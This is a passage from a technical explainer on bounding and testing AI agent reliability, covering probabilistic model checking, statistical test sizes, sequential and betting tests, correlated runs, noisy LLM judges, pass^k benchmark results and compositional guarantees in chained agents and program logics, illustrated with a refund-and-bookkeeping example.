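Some work computes safe bounds without a full model of the agent's behavior. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that an agent breaks a security policy when the checks are unreliable. Suppose two detectors each miss a customer's bank details 5% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would miss them 0.25% of the time, but if they fail on the same messages, it could be 5%. The method's bound holds for any correlation between the errors.

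There is still little research of this kind. Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026 for work on specifying, verifying and enforcing the plans of language-model agents. Of the 38 studies they included, 13 used temporal logic and only one, ProbGuard, used a probabilistic model. This count is somewhat too low because their search missed AgentGuard, which had appeared in September 2025 and which they found only when they repeated the search a year later. They also report that existing verified systems handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions, while long programming tasks can take hundreds.

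### The result holds for the model

A model checker can prove that the refund chain reaches D within four steps with probability 0.960, but it can't prove that the chain describes the agent. Certificates and verified code remove errors in the calculation, but not errors in the transition probabilities it uses.

The chain assumes, for example, that after a timeout the next attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Suppose instead that 8% of requests arrive during an outage that lasts longer than four steps, and that the rest behave as before. The chance of staying in R at the first step is still 8%, but none of the delayed requests can recover in time, so the probability of a refund within four steps falls from 0.960 to 0.886. The designer could add an "outage" state, but only after noticing that timeouts tend to follow one another.

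A learned model has another gap, because it contains only observed behavior. If the agent has never paid at once while AgentGuard was monitoring it, the MDP has no such action, and even a check of "every policy" doesn't cover it. Koohestani acknowledges that runtime verification can't prove anything about paths it hasn't observed. A new version of the language model or an unfamiliar kind of request could lead the agent down one of those paths, and the computed probability wouldn't change until the failures appeared in the traces.

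## Estimating the probability from test runs

A tester who doesn't trust the model can run the agent instead. In statistical model checking, the tester starts the agent many times in a state where R holds, checks on each trace whether D follows within 4 steps, and uses the number of successes to bound the true probability. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) describes the method for simulated systems, but it works the same way for a real agent in a test environment. The tester doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, and the number of runs doesn't grow with the number of states, whereas learning every transition of a Markov chain takes many more runs.

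The deadline makes each run easy to score because the result is known after at most four steps. Without a deadline, a request that has gone back and forth between R and V might still succeed later, so before giving up on a run, the tester has to know which states a request can never leave.

The result can be wrong by chance, so it comes with a confidence level. A bound has 95% confidence if the procedure that produced it gives a false bound at most 5% of the time, and this 5% is the error probability δ. The 95% confidence applies to the test and is separate from the guarantee level of 0.95, which describes how reliably the agent meets its goal.

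### Tests that allow few or no failures

Suppose the agent succeeds in all n runs. If its true success probability is below 0.95, the chance of this happening is below 0.95ⁿ. The tester chooses n so that this chance is at most 0.05:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

59 successes in 59 runs support "at least 0.95" with 95% confidence. The same calculation gives 299 runs for "at least 0.99" and 2,995 for "at least 0.999". As a rule of thumb, the number of runs needed is 3 divided by the allowed failure rate.

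The refund agent would probably fail this test, even though it meets its guarantee. With a success probability of 0.96, it has only a 9% chance of 59 successes in a row. A test can allow some failures if it has more runs:

| Failures allowed | Runs for "at least 0.95" | Runs for "at least 0.99" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has a 55% chance of passing the 59-run test for the 95% threshold and an 87% chance of passing the 124-run version. The refund agent's chance rises only to 12%, because its 96% success rate is close to the threshold. The tester has to choose the table row before starting the test.

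### Estimating the success rate

A tester may want an estimate of the success rate and not just a verdict. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of runs after which the observed rate is within ε of the true one, with error probability δ:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With δ = 0.05, this comes to 738 runs for ε = 0.05 and 18,445 for ε = 0.01. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs.

The formula requires more runs than necessary because it allows for every possible success rate, including 0.5, where results vary most. The exact binomial, or Clopper–Pearson, interval adapts to the data. If k of n runs succeed, its lower end is the success rate at which k or more successes would have probability δ/2, and its upper end is the rate at which k or fewer would. According to Budde and colleagues, this interval needs at most 9,701 runs for ε = 0.01. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical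 Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the exact interval always lies inside the Hoeffding interval.

Suppose the refund agent succeeds in 960 of 1,000 runs. Hoeffding's inequality puts the true rate between 0.917 and 1, and the exact interval is 0.946 to 0.971. Even the narrower interval includes rates below 0.95, so the shop still can't promise a success rate of 0.95.

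The interval in most textbooks is less safe because it relies on the bell curve. After 59 successes in 59 runs, it has zero width, as if the agent could never fail. Budde and colleagues found that five of the eight tools that work with a fixed number of runs used a sound method by default, but PRISM did not.

### Stopping early

Testing costs money, so testers like to check the results as they come in and stop once the results look good. The bounds above don't hold under this practice. Suppose a tester runs the 59-run test, sees a failure, continues to 93 runs hoping for no more, and then continues to 124. Each test alone would wrongly pass an agent whose true success rate is just below 0.95 about 5% of the time. Together they pass it about 9% of the time, and each further check increases that chance.

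Stopping as soon as an exact interval is narrow enough fails for a related reason, since its width depends on the observed rate. Budde and colleagues found that only two of the ten tools that determine automatically when to stop are sound.

The sequential probability ratio test lets the tester decide after every run whether to stop. The tester picks two success rates, say 0.94 and 0.96, and keeps a ratio that starts at 1. Each success multiplies the ratio by 0.96/0.94, and each failure multiplies it by 0.04/0.06. The agent passes if the ratio reaches 19 and fails if it drops to 1/19, which keeps both kinds of error at about 5%. A run of 140 straight successes is enough to pass, and each failure cancels about 19 successes. An agent with a true rate of 0.90 fails after roughly 140 runs on average, and one with a rate of 0.98 passes after roughly 240. An agent with a true rate between 0.94 and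 0.96 can pass or fail, so passing is evidence that the rate is above 0.94. A team that wants to promise 0.95 has to use 0.95 as the lower rate.

Another method treats the test as a bet against the claim that the agent's success probability is at most 0.95. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 0.98/0.95 after each success and by 0.02/0.05 after each failure. If the claim is true, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore check the stake after every run, continue for as long as the budget lasts, and stop and reject the claim if the stake reaches 20. With no failures, this takes 97 runs, compared with 59 for the fixed test. Replacing 0.98 with 1 produces the 59-run test, in which a single failure reduces the stake to zero.

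Statisticians call such a running stake an e-process. A confidence sequence applies the same idea to intervals. It gives a new interval after every run, and there is a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true rate.

### Runs that are not independent

All of these formulas assume that each run is an independent draw. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that language-model agents violate this assumption, because each step of a trace depends on the steps before it and the same instruction can lead to different plans. This is a serious problem if you count each step as a sample, but it matters less if you count whole runs, because two runs can follow different plans and still be independent, as long as each starts from a clean state and is counted once.

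Whole runs become dependent when they share memory or outside conditions. If the agent remembers earlier requests, a mistake it learns in one run can make every later run fail. If payment outages last for hours, 59 runs in one afternoon without an outage count as a single observation of the payment service.

The most common shared factor is the task. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports repeated runs of a Claude Sonnet model on 87 tasks, in which 78% of the variation in results was between tasks and 22% was between runs of the same task. At that correlation, a tester learns about as much about the average from five runs of one task as from 1.2 runs on different tasks. Suppose the shop tests 12 requests five times each and all 60 runs succeed. If repeats of a request always gave the same result, the 60 runs would count as 12 successes, which support only a success probability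 of "at least 0.78".

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gives a good example of how to account for correlation between runs of the same task. Li, Ko and colleagues ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, and reset the database before every run. To calculate an interval, they repeatedly sampled tasks at random, keeping each task's 20 results together. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs, with an interval from 62.8% to 70.2%. Treating all 10,140 runs as independent would have given a margin of 0.9 percentage points instead of 3.7.

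Bensalem and colleagues point to martingale bounds and e-processes for handling dependence within a trace, though e-processes give wider intervals. They add that nobody has yet extended these methods to agents with several layers that each need their own guarantee.

### Different tasks and different models

A measured success rate depends on the mix of tasks tested. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 69% of retail runs and 8% of car insurance runs, and that even Claude Opus 5 ranged from 81% in retail to 50% in hotel and travel bookings. A shop can draw its test requests at random from real ones, or test each kind of request separately. To promise a success probability of at least 0.95 for card payments and for bank transfers, with 95% confidence that both promises hold, it needs 72 runs of each with no failures.

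The customers in a test may differ from real ones too. The simulated customers of Li and colleagues are patient, never change their minds and are told to state only facts they were given. They didn't always follow that instruction. Two language models flagged 6.3% of the customers' replies as containing unsupported claims, although human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they checked.

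The test also needs a rule for runs in which a service crashes. Li and colleagues count these runs as failures. If the shop's guarantee assumes a working payment service, the shop should exclude runs in which that service failed, but it has to set this rule before seeing the results.

When a provider updates the model behind the agent, the old test results no longer apply. Bensalem and colleagues say the probabilities must then come from fresh traces. A newer model isn't always better on a given set of tasks. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 65.4% of runs and the later GPT-6 Astra in 58.3%.

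Running the old and new versions on the same tasks makes a change easier to detect. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) counts the tasks that an agent solves on every run and applies McNemar's test, which considers only the tasks whose status has changed. Suppose the new refund agent fails at least once on 15 requests that the old one handled correctly on every run, and 5 requests change in the other direction. If both directions were equally likely, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 4%.

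### A checker that makes mistakes

So far, the tester has known for certain whether each run succeeded. In practice a program or a language model often judges the outcome, and it can be wrong. Suppose an agent truly succeeds in 60% of runs, and the checker accepts 98% of the good runs and 20% of the bad ones. The measured success rate is

0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.668.

More runs would only make the tester more certain of the wrong number. An accepted run has a 0.588 / 0.668, or about 88%, chance of being good, so roughly one in eight accepted refunds is a failure.

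The checker's errors can also make an agent look worse than it is. For the refund agent, whose true success probability is 0.96, the same checker would give an estimate of 0.949, and the agent would appear to miss its guarantee. Because few of this agent's runs are bad, the checker would wrongly reject more good runs than it would wrongly accept bad ones. The two errors cancel out at a true success rate of about 0.91.

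A tester who knows the error rates can undo them. Let a be the probability that the checker accepts a good run, b the probability that it accepts a bad one, and m the measured rate. Then m = aθ + b(1 − θ), where θ is the true rate, and solving for θ gives

θ = (m − b) / (a − b).

In the example, the corrected estimate is (0.668 − 0.20) / 0.78 = 0.60. This formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models.

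The values of a and b must also be estimated, usually from a sample of runs that people have judged by hand. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimates a as the share of good runs in that sample that the checker accepts, and b as the share of bad runs that it accepts. These estimates add uncertainty. If the sample has 100 bad runs and the true value of b is 0.2, the checker could easily accept 12 or 28 of them, which would make the corrected rate 0.64 or 0.55 respectively. More test runs would not narrow that range unless people also judged them by hand.

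The correction works badly when a and b are close together, because the variance of the estimate grows as 1/(a − b)². It is easy to build a checker with this problem. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs and found that 85% ended cleanly, with a final message that reported completion and asked no question. A checker that tested only for such an ending would have b = 0.85, so a − b could be at most 0.15, and the variance would be at least 44 times as large as with a − b = 1.

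*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one model's error rates to correct another's score. Suppose a second agent also succeeds 60% of the time but writes more convincing closing messages, so the checker accepts 40% of its bad runs. Its measured rate is 0.748. Correcting this with b = 0.20 gives 0.70, so the second agent appears ten percentage points better than the first, even though both succeed equally often.

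### Repeated success on the same task

Benchmarks for agents increasingly run each task several times. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench introduced a measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of the same task, averaged over the tasks. The older measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of the k runs succeeds. If θₓ is the agent's success probability on task x, then

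pass^k = average of θₓᵏ

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − θₓ)ᵏ.

When k = 1, pass^k and pass@k are equal. As k grows, pass^k falls and pass@k rises. For example, an agent that succeeds half the time on every task has a pass^4 of 6% and a pass@4 of 94%. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half scores 50% on both. For refunds, pass^k is the relevant measure unless something can detect a failed run and safely start another.

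One can estimate pass^k from n runs with c successes by calculating the share of k-run groups that contain only successes. With 15 successes in 20 runs, 1,365 of the 4,845 groups of four qualify, which gives 28%. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power gives 32%, but this method overestimates pass^k on average.

In the best-known early result, from 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single run and on 25% in all eight of eight runs, as *Beyond pass@1* (2026) recounts. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports in *τ-knowledge* that leading models now routinely exceed 80% in a single run on the older τ-bench domains.

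Its successor, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), is harder. It has 97 banking tasks in which the agent has to find the rules, and even some of its tools, in about 700 documents. In March 2026 the best single-run result was 25.5%, from GPT-5.2, and no setup had a pass^4 above 13.4%. Sierra later measured 37.4% for GPT-5.5, with a pass^4 of 20.6%. Qwen3.8 Max now leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, but Artificial Analysis lists no pass^k.

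The 20 runs per task by Li and colleagues give the most detailed picture of repeated success in recent models:

| Model | Success in a single run | Tasks solved at least once in 20 runs | Tasks solved in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 of 507 | 241 of 507 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 | 128 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 440 | 82 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 | 231 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 476 | 68 |

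The counts are safer to compare than the paper's pass^20 percentages. Claude Opus 5's 47.5% is exactly the share of tasks it solved in all 20 runs, but the other four models' percentages also include partial credit for tasks solved in most runs.

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same single-run score, but GPT-6 Astra had mixed results on only 129 tasks, while Kimi K3 had them on 408. A shop that used Kimi K3 could gain a lot from checking each refund and retrying the failures, provided a failed attempt hadn't already moved money. Retries would help less with GPT-6 Astra, because about 70% of its failed runs were on tasks it never solved.

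Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models and concluded that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Their score also covers things like robustness to reworded instructions, so it isn't directly comparable with pass^k. The newest models in the table look more encouraging on repeated success. The number of tasks solved every time rose from 128 for GPT-5.4 to 231 for GPT-6 Astra, even though the single-run score fell.

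Twenty successes in a row on one task show, with 95% confidence, only that the success probability on that task is at least 0.86. Showing a probability of at least 0.95 separately for each of the 507 tasks, at the same confidence, would take at least 59 runs per task, or about 30,000 runs per model.

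## Carrying out goals in sequence

Suppose that after each refund, a second agent does the bookkeeping by matching the refund to the right order in the shop's accounts. The refund agent is guaranteed to reach D within 4 steps with probability at least 0.95. D is the activation condition of the bookkeeping goal, which has a deadline of 3 steps and a guarantee level of 0.98. The shop wants to know how reliable the two agents are together, preferably without testing every combination of agents it might use.

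### The chaining rule

Two guarantees chain under two conditions:

1. The first goal's outcome lies inside the second goal's activation condition, so the second goal applies wherever the first agent succeeds.
2. The second goal's level holds from every state in its activation condition.

The probability levels then multiply and the deadlines add. The shop can promise that a valid request leads to a refund and a correct entry in the accounts within 7 steps, with probability at least 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931. This is Hoare's rule of composition with probabilities added. The first outcome must also last until the second agent starts, which it does here because D is final.

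The rule doesn't assume that the two agents fail independently. Let q(s) be the probability that the bookkeeping agent succeeds from state s, and let α(s) be the share of successful refunds that end in s. Then

P(both succeed) = P(refund succeeds) × Σₛ α(s) · q(s).

Every q(s) is at least 0.98 and the shares add up to 1, so the sum is at least 0.98 whatever the shares are. If an outage can slow down both agents, the outage is part of the state in which the bookkeeping agent starts, so the 0.98 bound has to hold during an outage too.

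### When the second level is only an average

Suppose some refunds get a new reference number from the bank. The bookkeeping agent matches a refund with its original number with probability 0.99 (an easy state), but one with a new number only with probability 0.50 (a hard state). The shop tests the agent on last year's refunds, 2% of which had new numbers, and measures

0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.980.

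But the refund agent uses a payment service that assigns new numbers in 30% of cases. The bookkeeping agent then succeeds with probability 0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.843, and the pair succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.843, or about 0.80. This is far below 0.931, even though neither agent has become worse since its own test.

The success probability that holds from every state is 0.50, so the chaining rule guarantees only 0.475 for the pair. Excluding the hard states from the refund goal's outcome wouldn't help much, because almost a third of refunds would then count as failures. It is better to add a step that looks up the original number before the bookkeeping starts. If that step always worked, the pair would succeed with a probability of at least 0.94.

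Robots show the same problem on a larger scale. In *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers*, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) tested ten skills of a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. In a simulated kitchen, the skills succeeded 98.0% of the time on their own. When one skill directly followed another, the second succeeded only 14.2% of the time, across 640 handoffs between 64 pairs of skills. Returning the arm to its starting pose raised this to 82.8%, and putting displaced objects back as well raised it to 92.8%. Hiding those objects from the camera without moving them made no significant difference.

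After the robot opened the middle drawer, it failed to push a plate in all ten attempts, but it succeeded in all ten once the drawer was closed. The arm was repeating its usual movement and hitting whatever the previous skill had left in the way. The open drawer disrupted five of the nine skills that could come next, but three still worked at least nine times out of ten. Zhang and colleagues call requirements such as a closed drawer "hidden preconditions". They can't be inferred from the task description because they depend on the path that a particular policy takes.

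Their remedy is to record the space that the arm sweeps through during a skill's successful solo runs. Before the skill starts, a program checks that space and clears anything earlier skills left there. A program of about 30 lines closed the drawer in 98.6% of attempts, while asking the model to close it worked in 0.4%. With a planner that also chose the order of the skills, the robot completed 93.8% of 128 chains of three or four goals, compared with 29.7% when the order was random and only the arm was reset.

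### Subtasks with entry and exit conditions

*Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) builds the chaining rule into a method for training agents. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to agents that observe only part of their surroundings. The running example is a labyrinth of rooms, some of which contain lava. The agent must have at least a 0.95 probability of getting from the top left corner to a goal in the bottom left without touching the lava.

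The agent consists of subsystems, each of which handles one subtask, such as crossing a room. A subsystem c has four parts:

- **Entry conditions I_c:** the states in which it may start.
- **Exit conditions F_c:** the states it should reach.
- **Time limit T_c:** the number of steps it may take.
- **Policy π_c:** the rule it learns for choosing actions.

I_c, F_c and T_c correspond to an activation condition, an outcome and a deadline. To meet the subtask requirement, the policy must reach F_c within T_c steps from every state in I_c, with probability at least p_c.

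A collection of subsystems is composable if, for any two of them, the exit conditions of one lie either entirely inside or entirely outside the entry conditions of the other. If they overlapped only partly, the choice of the next subsystem would depend on exactly where the last one stopped. For example, if the bookkeeping agent accepted only card refunds, D would only partly overlap its activation condition, and the shop would first have to split D into card refunds and bank transfers.

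Composability allows the labyrinth to be described by a much smaller model, which the paper calls the high-level model. It merges all states in which the same subsystems can start, and adds a goal state and a failure state. Running subsystem c leads to its exit with probability p_c and to failure with probability 1 − p_c. The model is a parametric MDP, meaning that its transition probabilities contain unknowns, here the p_c. A meta-policy chooses which subsystem to run next.

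Theorem 1 connects the two levels. If every subsystem achieves its p_c from every one of its entry states, then under any meta-policy,

P(agent reaches the goal in the labyrinth) ≥ P(high-level model reaches its goal state).

The proof covers one successful path through the high-level model at a time, such as subsystems 0, 4, 5 and 9 in that order. If the meta-policy makes no random choices, this path has probability p₀ · p₄ · p₅ · p₉. Many runs through the labyrinth follow this path, and induction, adding one subsystem at a time, shows that their total probability is at least as large as the path's. The induction step uses the weighted average from the chaining rule, because the next subsystem succeeds with probability at least p_c wherever the last one stopped. No run follows two paths, so the bounds for all the paths can be added.

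In the proof, a policy uses only what it has observed since its own subsystem took over. If a language model does the whole job in one conversation, what happened during the refund could affect how it does the bookkeeping. The theorem would then apply only if the entry conditions included the conversation and p_c held for every conversation that could arise.

### Splitting a requirement among subtasks

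A designer usually starts with a requirement for the whole task and has to work out what to ask of each part. Neary and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem that looks for the smallest sum of the p_c for which some meta-policy still meets the overall requirement. Let x(s, c) be the expected number of times that the agent runs subsystem c in high-level state s. The problem is to minimise Σ p_c subject to

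Σ_c x(s, c) = start(s) + Σ x(s′, c′) · p_c′ for every state s except goal and failure,

Σ x(s′, c′) · p_c′ ≥ 0.95 for the goal state,

with every x at least 0 and every p_c between 0 and 1. The sums over s′ and c′ cover the subsystems whose success leads to the state in question, and start(s) is 1 for the initial state and 0 otherwise. The first constraint means that the agent leaves each state as often as it arrives there. The second is the overall requirement.

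The problem is bilinear because it multiplies the unknowns x and p_c, but a commercial solver can find the best solution for a model of this size. The solution also gives the meta-policy, which picks subsystem c in state s with probability proportional to x(s, c).

For a fixed chain of n subtasks with an overall requirement of 0.95, the sum of the required success probabilities is smallest when each subtask has the same requirement, 0.95^(1/n). That is about 0.975 for two subtasks and 0.99 for five. Subsystems that aren't on the chosen route need no training, so their requirement can be 0. If one agent can't improve, the others have to make up for it. For example, if the refund agent can't improve beyond 0.96 and the overall requirement is 0.92, the bookkeeping must succeed with a probability of at least 0.92 / 0.96, or about 0.958.

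The sum of the p_c is a crude measure of effort because it treats an improvement from 0.98 to 0.99 as no harder than one from 0.50 to 0.51. Designers could give a larger weight to a subtask they know is harder than the rest.

### The training loop

The method alternates between splitting the requirement and training:

1. Solve the optimisation problem to get a requirement p_c for each subsystem.
2. Choose the subsystem that is furthest below its requirement and train it for a while (50,000 steps in the labyrinth).
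3. Run its policy 300 times from randomly chosen entry states and record the success rate.
4. Require p_c to be no lower than this rate, since the subsystem already achieves it. If the subsystem has used up its training budget (500,000 steps), also require p_c to be no higher.
5. Use the measured rates to compute the best meta-policy and its predicted success. Stop if this exceeds 0.95, and otherwise go back to step 1.

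The loop always ends because the budgets are finite. If they run out before the agent meets the requirement, the optimisation problem has no solution, and the designer has to lower the requirement, allow more training or divide the task differently.

The first labyrinth was a grid with 1,600 states, in which each action had a 10% chance of being replaced by another one. The loop began with the shortest route, straight down through the lava rooms, and trained only the four subsystems on it. Subsystem 4, which crosses the upper lava room, needed a success rate of 0.97 but had reached only 0.88 when it hit its training limit. The whole system had trained for 800,000 steps by the time the loop switched to a detour around the lava. The detour used five subsystems that each needed a success rate of 0.99, and the loop trained them until the predicted success rate rose above 0.95.

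When the agent saw only a small image of its surroundings, subsystem 4 did better, with a success rate of 0.94. The predicted success of the shortest route was 0.91, which was 0.04 below the required level, so the loop again switched to the detour. The loop also switched to the detour in a third version, where the agent had to push a ball through the labyrinth in a physics simulator.

For comparison, Neary and colleagues trained a single policy to do the whole task. In the grid, it took about 30 million steps to meet the requirement, compared with under 2 million for the subsystems. In the ball version, the single policy hadn't met it after more than 13 million steps, while the subsystems had after 450,000. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because someone had given the subsystems their entry and exit conditions, which identify useful intermediate steps of the task.

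Another experiment used the same six rooms, arranged into four labyrinths. Training three subsystems for the first labyrinth took 150,000 steps. The second reused two of these subsystems and required training only one more. In the fourth, every subsystem on the route came from an earlier labyrinth, so before the agent took a step there, the method could predict that it would meet the requirement.

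### Moving the subtasks to a real robot

Neary, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, used the method to drive a Warthog, a wheeled ground robot, around a building. They trained the policies in a fast simulator, tested them in a slower one that ran the robot's full software, and then ran them on the real vehicle.

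A subtask could start with the robot within 3 metres and 0.5 radians of a given position and heading, and it had to end with the robot within 1 metre and 0.4 radians of the next position and heading. The exit conditions were tighter than the entry conditions at the same point, so each exit region fitted inside the next entry region, as composability requires.

The overall requirement was again 0.95. In 100 test runs per subtask, only one of the six subtasks on the route fell below its own requirement, at 0.90 instead of 0.95, and further training raised it to 1.00. If the route uses all six subtasks, the published requirements multiply to only 0.90, so an agent that just met each one could have missed the overall target. The measured rates after retraining, however, multiply to 0.95.

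A barricade on the route then reduced one subtask's success rate to zero. The method planned a route around the other side of the building, kept two of the old policies and trained four new ones. The new combination succeeded five times in a row in the slower simulator. On the real robot, the success rate measured in simulation did not hold for one of the new subtasks. The robot never reached the required heading, probably because it was turning on loose gravel.

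The team relaxed the headings at which this subtask had to start and finish. That also changed where the previous subtask ended and the next one began, so they retrained all three. The robot then completed the task consistently. When two agents share a condition, changing it for one also changes the other's goal.

### Estimates in place of worst cases

Theorem 1 requires each subsystem's success probability from its worst entry state, but the training loop measures an average over randomly chosen entry states. The bookkeeping agent's measured 0.980 was such an average. Neary and colleagues describe their numbers as rough estimates, particularly in the ball version, where each subtask has infinitely many entry states. Their predictions closely matched the whole system's observed success rates, which is good evidence that the estimates work in those labyrinths but does not make the averages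 lower bounds.

Sampling error adds to the problem. A subsystem that succeeds in 297 of 300 runs has a measured rate of 0.99, but the 95% interval extends down to about 0.97, and five stages at 0.97 all succeed only 86% of the time. The loop also stops as soon as the measured rates look good enough, which makes it more likely to accept rates that are too high by chance.

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) instead proves that the level holds from every starting state. Along with each policy, the method learns a function V that gives every state a number. V is at most 1 where the stage starts and at least λ in the unsafe region, and on average it falls with every step until the agent reaches its target. Like the tester's stake in the betting test, V has at most a 1/λ chance of ever reaching λ, because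 it starts no higher than 1 and doesn't grow on average. The agent therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/λ. The paper also proves a tighter bound, which in its example raises the level for λ = 100 from 0.99 to 0.9987.

They tested the method on a square of nine rooms with random disturbances. It couldn't verify a single policy for the whole route, but it could verify a route split into three stages. The guaranteed probabilities of success were low, at 75.1% for one crossing between neighbouring rooms and 57.7% for a longer one. Even three stages at 75.1% each would together guarantee only 42%. None of the plotted runs hit a wall, so the true probabilities are probably much higher. The method also needs equations for how the environment responds to each action, and nobody has these for an online shop.

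### Programs with an error bound

When ordinary code calls an agent as one of its steps, a proof about the code can keep track of how much each step adds to the risk of failure. In *A program logic for union bounds* (Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2016), a Hoare triple has an extra number β. The triple {P} C {Q} with error β means that from every state where P holds, C ends in a state that violates Q with probability at most β. The sequence rule is:

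If {P} C₁ {S} has error β₁ and {S} C₂ {Q} has error β₂, then {P} C₁; C₂ {Q} has error β₁ + β₂.

Adding the errors relies on the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. For the refund and the bookkeeping, the errors add up to 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07, so both succeed with probability at least 0.93. Multiplying the levels, 0.95 and 0.98, gave 0.931. The difference is small when failures are rare, but the sum becomes useless for long chains of unreliable steps. For twenty steps with an error of 0.05 each, the errors add up to 1, so the guaranteed probability of success is 0, while the product of the levels is still 0.36.

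The error of an "if" statement is the larger of its two branches' errors, because only one branch runs. A loop that runs at most k times has k times the error of one pass. Proving two postconditions together also adds their errors.

Barthe and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that adds random noise to each option's score to protect privacy, then picks a nearly best option. To keep the total error at β for a list of n options, the proof allows each noise value an error of β/n. This divides the total evenly among the steps, like the equal split in the labyrinth.

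An advantage of adding errors is that P, S and Q remain ordinary conditions on a single state. An extra variable can record the error used so far, and the rest of the proof is then standard Hoare logic. Each random draw has an axiom that gives a condition on the result and the largest probability of violating it. A designer could treat a call to a tested agent in the same way and prove the surrounding code correct up to that error. But β has to hold from every state that satisfies the precondition, so an average from a test isn't enough here either.

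Later work extended the idea. *An Assertion-Based Program Logic for Probabilistic Programs* (2018) shows how to translate these proofs into a more expressive logic, and *Trace Abstraction Modulo Probability* (2018) models another proof technique on the union-bound logic. *Higher-order probabilistic adversarial computations* (2021) covers programs that take other programs as input.

The sequence rule adds the same error for the second step whatever the first one produced. *Error Credits* (Aguirre, Haselwarter and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by treating the allowed error as a resource that a proof can divide and use up. A proof with ε credits can use them to rule out an event of probability at most ε. It can also assign different amounts to different outcomes of a random step, as long as their probability-weighted average equals the amount it had before the step.

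This helps with the bookkeeping agent, which needs 0.01 credits after an easy refund and 0.50 after a hard one. A failed refund needs a full credit. If refunds fail with probability 0.05 and 30% of the successful ones are hard, the proof needs

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × (0.70 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.50) = 0.199

credits at the start, so the pair succeeds with probability at least 0.801. The union-bound logic would have to charge 0.50 after every refund, for a total error of 0.55. The better result requires knowing how often hard states occur, or at least an upper limit.

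A program that runs forever counts as correct in these proofs, as it does in Hoare's original triples. Aguirre and colleagues give the example of a program that returns the right answer with probability 5/8, returns a wrong one with probability 1/4 and otherwise never stops. Its proof needs only 1/4 of a credit. They also define a stricter version in which running forever counts as a failure, so the proof would need 3/8. A goal with a deadline needs the stricter version, or a step counter that ends every run.

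The 2026 paper *Verifying Exact Samplers for Continuous Distributions with a Discrete Program Logic* extends error credits to random numbers drawn from a continuous range, and *Elton* (2026) deals with programs that face an adversary.

For agents based on language models, Bensalem and colleagues sketch a chain of three checks, using the example of a robot that visits patients. The first checks the plan against the caregiver's instructions and the rules, the second checks whether the robot may act in its present surroundings, and the third controls its movements. Each check guarantees what the next one assumes. If each check's probability of success is conditional on the earlier checks having succeeded, multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that all three succeed. If the designer knows only how often each check succeeds overall, adding the failure rates gives an upper limit on the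 chance that any check fails.

### The cost of testing stage by stage

Suppose a job has five stages in a row and the shop wants to promise a 0.95 probability that the whole job succeeds. Each stage then needs a success probability of about 0.99. To make the promise with 95% confidence, the shop can test each stage at 99% confidence, since the five 1% risks of a wrong result add up to 5%. If no run fails, this takes 459 runs per stage, compared with 59 runs if the shop tests the whole job at once.

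| Test | Runs without a failure | Chance of passing if each stage fails once in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole job, 95% confidence | 59 | 74% |
| Five stages, 99% confidence each | 5 × 459 = 2,295 | 10% |

A run of one stage is shorter than a run of the whole job, but if all the stages are equally long, the 2,295 stage runs take as many steps as 459 complete runs, almost eight times as many as the 59. The gap grows with the number of stages because each stage needs a higher level. With ten stages, each needs a level of about 0.995, and the total is more than 10,000 stage runs.

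Another advantage of complete runs is that each stage starts from the states the previous stage actually produces. Sixty complete runs of the refund and the bookkeeping would probably have exposed the problem with the new reference numbers. If the test cases came from last year's refunds, any number of separate tests could miss it.

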